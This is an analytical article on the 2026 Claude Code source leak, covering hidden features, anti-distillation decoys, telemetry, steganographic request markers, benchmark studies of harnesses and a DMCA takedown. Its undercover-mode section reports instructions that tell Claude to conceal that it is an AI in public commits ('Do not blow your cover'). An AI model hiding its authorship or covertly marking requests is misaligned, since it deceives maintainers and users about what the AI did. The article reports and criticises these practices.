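Engineer's Codex says the ticks come every few seconds, but Motles (2026), in *What did we learn from the March 31st Claude Code Source Leak?*, says they come every 30 seconds. *Kairos* gives no interval but describes the conditions for a tick and a mechanism that prevents ticks from coming too quickly.

With a 50,000-token conversation in the cache, each tick on Opus 4.6 would cost at least 2.5 cents. A tick every 30 seconds would cost at least $72 a day, and one every five seconds at least $432, even if the agent never found anything to do. To keep costs down, the agent has to sleep most of the time.

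Engineer's Codex also calls KAIROS "fully built", which goes further than the evidence. *Kairos* marks some of the central modules, including the one that turns proactive behaviour on and off, as build artifacts, and mostly lists their function names without showing how the functions work. The surrounding code shows where such an agent would connect to the rest of Claude Code, but not that it worked well enough to release.

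*KAIROS* says that setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROACTIVE=1` enables the proactive mode. But if the build had removed the code for that mode, the setting should have done nothing in the version customers had.

Some readers used the leak to predict products. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code*, written on the day of the leak with Claude's help, judged most of the hidden features final. *Inside Claude Code* said more cautiously that features with their flags off might appear in a future release.

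### What has shipped since

By late 2026, Anthropic offered several things that resemble parts of KAIROS:

- Claude Code has scheduled tasks, which run even when the session is otherwise idle.
- Anthropic's changelog mentions background sessions, which users start with `claude --bg`.
- Claude Managed Agents, a separate product for developers, got scheduled runs in a public beta on 9 June, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026).
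- The threads in the new Projects keep working after the user leaves the computer.
- Anthropic's *Claude Duet* presents a personal agent that looks after a user's inbox and calendar and sends a message when something needs attention. It is a research preview with a waiting list.

None of these is called KAIROS, and the similarities don't show that any of them uses its code. Scheduling, in particular, is common enough that Anthropic could easily have built it more than once.

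The flags gave a fair idea of Anthropic's interests. Readers who concluded in April that the company was working on agents that act without a prompt were right. But by December, Anthropic had released only pieces of the idea across several products, not a product called KAIROS inside Claude Code.

Code behind a flag is weak evidence of a product plan because it may be an experiment, a tool for staff, or a feature that nobody has got round to deleting. Even a feature that reaches customers can stay unfinished, as agent teams have. A release note or documentation page is much better evidence, since it at least commits the company to something users can try.

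Finished code may also have to wait for a model that is good enough, or cheap enough, to leave running all day, and a harness's source code can't show when that will happen. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers published on 13 November, attributes the renewed interest in such agents largely to models with better judgement and lower costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

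## Code that protected Anthropic's interests

Most of the code described so far helps Claude finish a task or limits the damage when something goes wrong. A smaller part of the snapshot served Anthropic itself by protecting the company's secrets, making its models harder to copy, enforcing its subscription terms and measuring how people used the product. Any software company might want these things, and most of the criticism was about how quietly Anthropic pursued them. Its statement on the leak, which Axios and others carried, covered the packaging mistake and customer data but didn't mention these features.

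### Undercover mode

When Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code on public projects, undercover mode adds instructions for writing commit messages and pull requests. Claude must not mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers, private repositories or Slack channels. It must also leave out the phrase "Claude Code", any mention that it is an AI, and the "Co-Authored-By" line that would credit it. The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) quotes the instruction "Do not blow your cover." The harness also stops telling Claude which model it is, according to the blog post *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*.

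Customers never had this mode, because the bundler removed it from their version. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* leaves out that detail, so a reader could easily think the mode applied to everyone. It was on by default for staff, and *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that it turned off only when the harness recognised the project as one of 17 private Anthropic repositories. An engineer could force it on but not off, and a comment gives the reason: "This guards against model codename leaks".

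That reason covers only some of the instructions. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic uses Claude to fix a login bug in someone else's public project, and the commit message could include any of these lines:

| Line | Reveals a company secret? | Reveals that an AI helped? | Undercover mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix token expiry in auth.ts | No | No | Allows it |
| Found while testing Claude Capybara | Yes, a codename | Yes | Forbids it |
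| Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6 | No, the model was already on sale | Yes | Forbids it |
| Written with help from an AI tool | No | Yes | Forbids it |

The second line is a good reason to have the mode. The third is less clear-cut, because the same credit would reveal a secret if the engineer were testing an unreleased model. But Anthropic could have avoided that by leaving out the model's name. Claude Code's interface already does something similar when it displays a codename as `cap*****-v2-fast`. The fourth line contains no secret, so forbidding it only hides the AI's part in the work.

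Alex Kim, an independent developer whose analysis Scientific American quotes, draws the same distinction: "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing." Defenders on Hacker News replied that the file mostly hides codenames and that any user can turn off the credit line in the settings. The engineer who submits a commit is also responsible for it, whatever tool wrote the first draft. These are fair points, but undercover mode turned off the credit line without giving the engineer the choice that customers have.

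Maintainers of projects that ban AI-written code or require contributors to declare it have the most reason to object. The instructions contain no exception for such projects. The Register suggests that Anthropic may have hidden AI authorship because of these bans, though nothing in the quoted code supports this. It's also unknown how often staff used the mode, or whether they used it to contribute to a project with a ban. Anthropic declined to comment to The Register and did not respond to Scientific American.

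Anthropic has since publicly committed to labeling its models' output. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company signed a European code of practice and that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 support machine-readable marks in what they generate. A maintainer reading a commit message would still need a credit in plain words.

### Decoy tools

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company that collected enough of Claude's sessions could teach its own model to choose tools and fix bugs much as Claude does, at much less cost than developing those skills from scratch.

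The snapshot contains a countermeasure against people who record Claude Code's traffic to train models. When it is on, Claude Code sends a request for Anthropic's servers to add fake tools, so the recordings contain false examples along with real ones. A model trained on a recording of the auth.test.ts repair might then learn to call tools that don't exist.

*The Real Cost of AI Engineering* says the servers put fake tool calls in the replies, while AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) says they put fake tools in the prompt. The leak doesn't show which account is right, because the quoted code only sends a request labelled "fake_tools" and the servers do the rest.

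Claude Code made the request only if Anthropic had included the feature in the build, the user was running the command-line version with a direct connection to Anthropic, and a remote switch was on. The switch was off by default, so perhaps no customer's session ever contained a decoy.

Anthropic had a serious reason to guard against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies of secretly using Claude on a massive scale to train rival models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Distillation isn't illegal, and leading American companies do it too, but copying Claude this way breaks Anthropic's terms of use.

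Decoys would put false data in the logs of honest customers as well as copiers. An honest customer might keep logs to study how Claude works, perhaps, or to test an internal tool. If the decoys go in the prompt, they would also take up some of the context window, and Claude might occasionally call one. Nobody has reported these problems, and Anthropic hasn't explained how it would prevent them.

A second countermeasure hides part of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's servers replace the text that Claude writes between tool calls with a summary, then restore the original when the conversation is sent back with the next request. Anyone recording the session gets only the summary, and so does the user, who may want to know why Claude chose a particular edit. In the snapshot, Anthropic was testing this on staff and measuring how much it slowed replies.

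A new format for tool calls looks like an ordinary way to cut costs. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* counts the format as a third layer of protection against copying, but the comment it quotes doesn't support this. The comment describes a saving of about 4.5% in output tokens and an experiment to measure it.

### Checking for the genuine program

Claude Code also attached a short code to each request. A compiled part of the program calculated this code from the request's contents, and Anthropic's servers could use it to check that the request came from Claude Code and not from another program impersonating it.

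A dispute over prices helps make sense of the check. A Claude subscription has a fixed monthly price, while developers who connect their own programs normally pay per token. According to *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026), outside tools were using Claude Code's internal connections to get Anthropic's Opus models at the subscription rate. AkitaOnRails dates the first blocks on subscription logins from unofficial programs to January 2026. In March, the open-source agent OpenCode removed its Claude login with the commit message "anthropic legal requests".

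Anthropic's terms now limit subscription logins to Claude Code and the Claude website. A company that sells a discounted service can reasonably restrict it to its own products. Anthropic may also have a technical reason, because Claude Code is carefully designed to reuse the prompt cache, and a program that wasn't would cost Anthropic more for the same work.

The check stopped customers who paid $100 or $200 a month from using their subscription in another tool they preferred. They would fail it just as a reseller would.

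Within a day of the leak, outside developers said they had reproduced the check. AkitaOnRails concludes that it had depended on nobody knowing how it worked. Secrecy is weak protection for any safeguard that runs on the user's computer, and Anthropic's stronger controls were bound to be on its servers.

### What Claude Code sends to Anthropic

The Register asked a security researcher, who used the pseudonym Antlers, to go through the source for signs of data collection. These were the main flows:

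| What Claude Code sends | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Requests to the model | Prompts, along with the file contents and command output that Claude works on |
| A report at launch | User, session, account and organisation IDs, the email address if there is one, the version, the platform, the terminal type and the active feature flags |
| A size measurement | The length of each request, without the text |
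| An error report | The current folder, which may reveal a project's name, plus the user ID, email address and similar details |

If the network is down, Claude Code saves the launch report on disk.

"If it's seen a file on your device, Anthropic has a copy," Antlers told The Register. That is roughly right for users who connect directly to Anthropic, though the copy includes only the text Claude read, which may be part of a long file. This isn't a secret, because any hosted coding agent has to send a file's text to the model before the model can work on it.

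Anthropic says it keeps individual users' data for five years if they let it use the data to improve models, and for 30 days if they don't. The Register gives 30 days as the standard for business customers, some of whom can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing.

The usage reports reveal much less than the requests. Soldani reports that by August 2026 the usage metrics excluded all code, prompts and file paths, and Claude Code removed file paths, email addresses and known types of password from error reports before sending them. This conflicts with what Antlers found in the error reports. Anthropic may have added the clean-up after the leak, or Antlers may have seen the code that gathers the details and missed a later step that removes them.

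Users can turn off both kinds of report, but turning off the usage metrics also stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags. Some features, including remote control from another device, may then stop working, which gives users a reason to leave the metrics on. Turning them off also doesn't affect requests to the model, which contain the user's code.

### Settings that Anthropic can change from a distance

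Besides switching feature flags from its servers, Anthropic can disable a particular release, because Claude Code checks at every launch whether its version is still allowed. For companies, Claude Code also fetches managed settings every hour and applies them immediately. These can override an employee's own settings and change environment variables, such as the one that sets the address Claude Code sends its requests to.

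If a release deleted files, Anthropic could stop people from using it within hours. Anthropic can also try a new feature on a few users first. Managed settings let a company remotely ban a risky command on every employee's machine.

The same controls mean that Claude Code may behave differently after someone has inspected it. It warns users about a "dangerous" change to managed settings, but Anthropic's code defines which changes count as dangerous. The Register also found a staff-only experiment that downloaded skills from a server and ran them. If Anthropic had turned it on for customers, whoever controlled the server could have sent instructions into their sessions. The Register calls this risk theoretical, and there is no sign that anyone did this.

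Shortly before the leak, Anthropic had addressed remote control in court, but for military rather than ordinary users. The US government had argued that the company might disable or alter its technology during military operations. In a declaration on 20 March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that staff couldn't log into a Defense Department system to change or disable a model, because "the technology simply does not function that way".

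The Register considers this credible for a classified network, provided the agency reaches Claude through a government cloud service and blocks automatic updates and data collection. Ramasamy was also talking about the model, while the leaked controls change the harness. Anthropic could change the tools, checks or instructions around an ordinary customer's model without changing the model itself.

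### Matching words for frustration

Claude Code checks prompts against a list of swear words, insults and phrases such as "this sucks" and "so frustrating". If it finds one, it appears to log that the user expressed something negative. The check is a regular expression, a text pattern that a computer can match almost instantly. Many readers found it funny that a language model company used one for this.

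Kim defended the choice to Scientific American, saying that asking a model to judge the mood of every prompt would be expensive at Claude Code's scale, while a text pattern costs almost nothing. Kim also said the result doesn't change how Claude responds and called it "a product health metric", which shows whether users get more or less frustrated from one release to the next.

The method will make mistakes. It would probably flag someone who pastes in an angry customer review and asks Claude to translate it, and miss someone who writes "that's the third time you've broken this test". These mistakes matter little for comparing releases as long as they stay about equally common, but they would matter a lot if Anthropic used the flags to judge individual people.

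Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worries that a signal collected for one purpose can end up serving another. "How you use that information is a separate governance question," she told Scientific American. Anthropic can learn little from the flag that it couldn't learn from the prompt, which its servers receive anyway. But a label is much easier than raw text to count, store and connect to an account. The code on the user's machine can't show whether Anthropic does any of this.

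### The hidden markers of 2026

On 30 June 2026, three months after the leak, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 was examining Claude Code version 2.1.196 to restore a disabled feature and noticed code that secretly marked some requests. Anthropic had deliberately hidden this code. A developer known as Thereallo independently published the same finding that day, according to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026). Both worked from the compressed program that every user receives, not from leaked source.

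The markers were in a sentence that Claude Code sends to the model, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, showed that the program could change its punctuation:

| What Claude Code detected | What it changed |
|---|---|
| The computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time | Slashes replaced the hyphens in the date |
| The requests went through an address on a hidden list | A slightly different apostrophe in "Today's" |
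| The address contained a Chinese AI lab's name, such as DeepSeek or Zhipu | A second variant of the apostrophe |
| The address matched on both counts | A third variant |

The sentence could therefore encode the answers to three yes-or-no questions, and hardly anyone would notice the difference on screen. Hiding information in ordinary-looking text is called steganography.

Most users never sent a marker, because the code ran only when someone had configured Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's. Resellers do this, but companies, researchers and people who switch between models also do it for legitimate reasons. The hidden list covered Chinese companies, AI firms and known resellers, and one entry was "cn", which matches every address under China's national domain. A university team in Shanghai with its own gateway at a .cn address would have sent the same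 markers as a local reseller.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, replied on X that the code was an "experiment" from March that "was meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation" (Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*). He added that the team had "actually been meaning to take this down for a while" because it now had stronger protections. Clubic dates the markers to April, so it's unclear whether the version that leaked on 31 March already contained them.

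Anthropic moved quickly to remove the code once it was public. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal on 1 July, and Shihipar said it would be in that day's release. 屠's *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (2026) points out that Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had kept the markers secret. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* notes that the company published no technical account of the episode, so outsiders don't know what its servers did with the markers or how long they kept the results.

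Reselling was a real problem. Belanger cites a Washington Post investigation that found $100-a-month subscriptions on sale for as little as $12. Secrecy is also useful here, since a reseller who knows about a signal can avoid it. Thereallo accepts that the aim made sense and says the feature wasn't malicious, but argues that a determined opponent could have avoided it anyway, so it would mostly have caught "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field and mentioned it in the release notes. Thereallo writes that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe".

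That harm is hard to measure, but it is probably greater for a coding agent than for most software. Users let Claude Code read their files and run commands, and they mostly rely on Anthropic's description of what the tool sends back.

On 3 July Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, in a memo that referred to "back-door risks". Alibaba had other reasons to avoid Anthropic's products, since Anthropic had accused it in June of the largest distillation attack yet on Claude. The term "back door" is also wrong for the markers Thereallo found, because they only sent information out and did not let an outsider into the system.

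## How much of an agent's performance comes from the harness

Some readers of the leaked source concluded that Claude Code was good because of its harness, the half-million lines of code around Claude. TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026) argued that the leak had disproved the belief that a model can do anything with simple prompts. Septryana (2026), in *6 Pillars of Claude Code's Harness Architecture (from the Source Leak)*, credited Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about language models, with an analysis of the source showing that the harness is "the secret sauce, not the model".

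Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, makes a more careful argument, without mentioning the leak:

1. Much of a programmer's work is finding files, running tests, reading errors and keeping track of what matters. A harness helps a model with all of these.
2. The same model therefore seems far more capable in Claude Code or Codex than in a plain chat window.
3. Without a harness, the best models have very similar abilities. Raschka's examples are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, whose weights anyone can download.
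4. The harness can therefore be what makes one product work better than another.

Raschka suspects that GLM-5 in a similar harness would perform about as well as Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but calls this speculative.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they compare having a harness with having none, while the conclusion compares one harness with another. Even a very simple harness can search files and run tests.

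The opposing view is that a strong model needs little around it. The model can search, edit and test through a single shell tool, and as models improve, the harness has less to correct. Barbaste and colleagues come close to this view when they write that "the floor is low". In their view, the 100-line Mini-SWE-Agent differs from the big products mainly in safety, recovery, cost management and extensions, and much less in how many tasks it completes.

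### What would count as evidence

It makes little sense to ask for a percentage. A model without a harness can't edit a file, so it would score zero on a coding benchmark, and so would a harness without a model. Researchers can instead change one thing at a time:

- **Same model, different harnesses.** This measures what a user gains by switching harness.
- **Same harness, different models.** This gives the first result something to be compared with.
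- **One component removed or added.** This shows which parts of a harness matter.

All three need repeated runs, because a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. A 3-point gain in a single run may therefore be due to chance rather than the harness.

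### Why Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores don't settle it

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Mini-SWE-Agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5, while the larger SWE-agent scored 73.2% with Opus 4. Opus 4.5 is newer than Opus 4, so the model alone could account for Mini-SWE-Agent's 3.6-point lead, or could even hide an advantage for the larger harness.

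Developers also report many of these scores themselves, at different dates and with different settings. Internet access is one setting that can invalidate a comparison. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, the agents fetched the real fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded those results and blocked access.

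### The same model in different harnesses

Liu and Han then ran seven models in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, using releases from late 2026. Their hardest set contained the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person at least an hour. These are the numbers of tasks passed, with repeat runs separated by commas:

| Model | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
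| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No harness wins consistently. Averaged over the seven models, Claude Code is 0.4 points ahead of Mini-SWE-Agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode, and both differences could easily be chance. At the median, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while switching the model changed 26%.

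Forty-five tasks are too few to detect a small effect, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on several hundred easier tasks. Across those models, Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent differed by 0.2 points in pass rate, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On Opus 5.5 alone, Claude Code passed 95.1% of the tasks, OpenCode 93.4% and Mini-SWE-Agent 93.1%. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and scores this high left little room for a larger one.

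SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) avoided this by using tasks from four private codebases and from programming contests published after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's Agent SDK, which runs Claude Code's loop, and 50.0% in Deep Agents, a harness that works with models from many companies. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's own harness and 54.4% in Deep Agents.

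The near-tie on Opus 4.8 may be the result of two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower on the repository tasks and almost 24 points higher on the contest problems. But the test included only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the test needs to be repeated.

Liu and Han cite two other experiments that found much larger gaps, of 24 and 27 points between harnesses running the same models. In one, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so the experiment partly measured how well each harness was connected.

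Some large effects are probably real, however. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set with Qwen3.8-27B, but led Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would misjudge how it performs with the other.

These results largely undermine the claim that Claude Code fixes more bugs than its rivals because of its harness. They do support the narrower claim that a harness can suit a particular model well or badly.

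### The same harness with different models

Changing the model has a much larger effect than changing the harness. In Claude Code, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 23% of attempts at the hard tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 81%. In Arjmandi's tests of Deep Agents, scores ranged from 19.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 54.4% for GPT-5.5.

The size of this effect depends on which models are compared, since a group of leading models would show a smaller range than one that also includes small, cheap models. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, on which twelve models differed by 16.8 points in the same harness, while five harnesses differed by 4.9 points with the same model. Most of these results come from single runs.

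These results don't test Raschka's suggestion about GLM-5, because they cover a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and compare it with a later Claude. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 22 and 19 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, far below Opus 5.5, which shows that Claude Code's harness can't make every model perform like Claude.

### Taking parts away

Liu and Han also removed parts of Claude Code itself, using Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks. The normal version passed 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three runs. Without the file-editing tools, the model had to edit through the shell, and it passed 36 and 37 in two runs. Without the shell, it passed 34, even though it could no longer run tests. The carefully designed editing tools were therefore not essential for this model, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Liu and Han didn't remove the retries or compaction.

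They matter much more for some others. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose parts they could switch off separately. These are their scores on SWE-bench Verified with a 128,000-token window:

| Model | All parts | No planning tool | Shell instead of file and search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
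| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The smallest Nemotron model lost more than half its score when it had only the shell, partly because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. The largest did slightly better with only the shell and cost about half as much, since it could combine several operations in one command. This suggests that strong models need less help, but Mistral had the best score with all the tools and lost 23 points without them. About a third of its shell-only runs ended without an edit. A model's familiarity with the shell may therefore matter as much as its general ability.

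For the two strongest models, planning cut the cost per task by about 30%, largely because they did less checking after an edit. Their scores fell by 2 points or less.

Context management mattered most when the context window was small. With a 32,000-token window, it raised the average SWE-bench score by almost 36 points, because most unmanaged runs overflowed and stopped. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was under 3 points. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a 20,480-token window, where shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of tasks fully solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Claude Code normally has at least 200,000 tokens, so its five methods for shrinking a conversation probably do little for a short bug fix. They should matter more in a session that lasts all day, which these benchmarks don't test.

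Fan and colleagues' results also support the order in which Claude Code applies those methods. Shortening old tool output first, and summarising only if that wasn't enough, was about as accurate as the other strategies and usually the cheapest. Keeping the removed text available was less useful, because the models almost never retrieved it.

### Adding parts to a bare harness

The automatic harness-building experiment that Barbaste and colleagues cite, from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), worked in the other direction, starting with a harness that had only a shell tool. In each of ten rounds, one agent analysed the failures, and another edited the harness and predicted which tasks the edit would fix. The software then checked the prediction and undid edits that hadn't worked.

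To find out which changes had helped, Lin and colleagues added each type separately to the starting harness. They measured this on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, not on SWE-bench:

| Harness, with GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 69.7% |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% |
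| All the changes | 77.0% |

The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but all the changes together gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues found that several of the changes made the agent recheck its work, so combining them wasted time on repeated checks.

The loss from the prompt is only about two tasks, so it could be chance. The gains should also be read with caution, because the software improved the harness on the same 89 tasks that Lin and colleagues used to score it, and they reported the best version. The "memory" consisted of 12 lessons drawn from those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness, without further changes, raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks in 500, but used 12% fewer tokens.

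The starting version, which had one tool, scored 69.7%, close to Codex at 71.9% and far above OpenCode at 47.2%. The harness clearly affected the score, but a larger harness didn't guarantee a higher one.

### Newer versions of a harness

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later releases of a harness solve more tasks with the same model, as they should if harness engineering steadily improved performance. The researchers ran 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, twice each on 50 SWE-bench tasks, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

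The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. The best result, 39%, came from an early release. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to almost 668,000 in the latest ones. Prompts and tool descriptions grew by 8%, and the agent made 18% more model calls. These increases compounded because the harness resends the conversation with every call.

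One update raised token use by 52% in a day without changing the success rate. It rewrote the search tools and changed how tool output reached the model. It passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code worked but not how the agent behaved. Users who notice a change like this often blame the model.

The study used one harness and one fairly weak model, and releases with more new features did tend to score higher. But Liu and Han found something similar in Claude Code. With Opus 5, a release from September 2025 passed 34 of the hard tasks, and one from a year later passed 35 or 36. The leaked version came between the two. The September 2025 release also cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it didn't turn on extended thinking by default.

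### What the benchmarks don't measure

A benchmark task counts as solved if the tests pass, but most of the leaked code had other jobs.

Arjmandi turned off the companies' own approval and sandboxing systems and ran each agent in a separate virtual machine. This made the comparison fair, but it removed much of what distinguishes Claude Code from Mini-SWE-Agent. A permission check rarely helps an agent pass a test and may prevent it from passing. Equal benchmark scores therefore don't weaken the case for permission checks, which depends on evidence such as how many dangerous commands they block.

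The choice of harness can greatly affect how many tokens an agent uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

Claude Code sometimes costs more to run than other harnesses, despite the work on its prompt cache. Its system prompt and tool definitions took up 16,600 tokens in Liu and Han's tests, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for Mini-SWE-Agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Opus 5.5, the average cost per attempt was almost the same in all three harnesses, at 39 to 42 cents. The smallest prompt didn't always mean the lowest cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mini-SWE-Agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and cost slightly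 more.

Liu and Han tested one small piece of Claude Code, the message that tells a model to resume after its reply hits the output limit. With Qwen3.8-27B, replies hit the limit in 52 Claude Code attempts, and only one of them ended there. OpenCode had no such message, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, of which 33 failed.

When OpenCode was given Claude Code's exact message and rerun on 41 of the affected tasks, its success rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, too small a change to rule out chance. The rule keeps an agent running, as Anthropic intended, but that doesn't mean the agent will find the answer.

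**Usability.** None of these experiments had a person at the terminal, so they couldn't test whether resuming yesterday's session saves time or whether an edit is easier to review than a shell command. As a rough substitute, Vats and Golev counted the turns in which an agent neither edits a file nor tries a new command, because someone watching has to wait through them. Resumable sessions and easier review may be good reasons to prefer Claude Code over a 100-line program that fixes as many bugs, but measuring their value would require a study of developers at work.

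## What rivals could copy, and what they did copy

The largest competitors hardly needed the leak to learn how to build a coding agent, though Axios wrote that it gave every competitor "a free engineering education". OpenAI and Google had already published the source of Codex and Gemini CLI, so anyone could read two complete commercial harnesses before 31 March 2026.

Outsiders knew some of Claude Code's design before the leak. Every user received the compressed program, and one blogger worked out several of its compaction methods from an earlier version that had no source map. Axios reports that other developers had already reverse-engineered the tool, which led Anthropic to send a takedown notice.

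### What was worth copying

| What leaked | Examples | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| General designs | The agent loop, permission rules, running safe tools in parallel | Low, because other harnesses had public versions |
| Exact settings and prompts | When to summarise, how often to retry, and the measurements behind those choices | High for a small team, lower for a large one |
| Product plans | KAIROS and other features behind flags | Moderate, for a few months |
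| Parts that depend on Anthropic | Deleting old results from the servers' cache | Low without similar servers |

Codex and Gemini CLI already had working loops, permission systems and sandboxes before the leak. But among the eight harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues were studying in April, they found some designs only in Claude Code, including deferred tool loading and a model that approves actions. Anthropic had described both publicly before the leak. Switching harness rarely changes how many bugs a model fixes, so even a perfect copy would probably have raised a rival's benchmark scores only slightly.

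Rivals could copy the exact settings and prompts. The prompts were mostly visible already, but the code comments were new, because compressing the code for publication removes them. A developer could learn from the comments how long a summary usually is, or how many calls repeated compaction failures can waste. A small team has too few users to measure such things. Some lessons, such as stopping after three failures, apply to any model. The exact token limits are less useful with other models, because Anthropic chose them for Claude.

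Axios considered the product roadmap the most important new information. But rivals had to guess which features would ship. A company that rushed to build its own KAIROS in April, for example, would have been copying a product that Anthropic still hadn't released in December.

Some parts of Claude Code depend on features of Anthropic's servers. OpenAI and Google run their own models, so they could build equivalents. Independent developers can use only what Anthropic offers publicly, though that includes a lot. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Pi sets its own cache markers and tracks how much money each cache miss wastes, and OpenCode supports the caching formats of six providers.

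Rivals also had a legal reason to prefer the open-source agents. Gemini CLI's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone reuse its code, even in a commercial product, while nobody had permission to reuse Claude Code's. A company whose engineers had read the leaked source would find it harder to argue that they had developed a similar feature independently.

Google has since become less open. In May 2026 it announced Antigravity CLI, a closed-source successor to Gemini CLI, and in June it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers.

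### One notice, 8,100 repositories

On the evening of 31 March, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove copies of their work. Ars Technica reports that the notice concerned a repository from a user called nirholas and nearly 100 forks, or copies made by other GitHub users.

GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, more than 80 times as many as Anthropic's notice had named. GitHub explained in a note quoted by Ars Technica that Anthropic had alleged that most or all of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original repository.

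Many of those repositories were forks of Anthropic's own public repository and contained no leaked code. GitHub had probably grouped them with the leaked copies. PiunikaWeb (2026) gives the example of Theo, a developer whose fork contained only a proposed edit to a skill. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown DMCA abuse and said it was illegal to file one against something that infringes no copyright. This slightly overstates the law, which penalises only people who knowingly make a false claim.

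Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removals to the 96 forks listed in its notice, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Boris Cherny said the wider takedown was "not intentional", and Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake". GitHub restored the legitimate forks.

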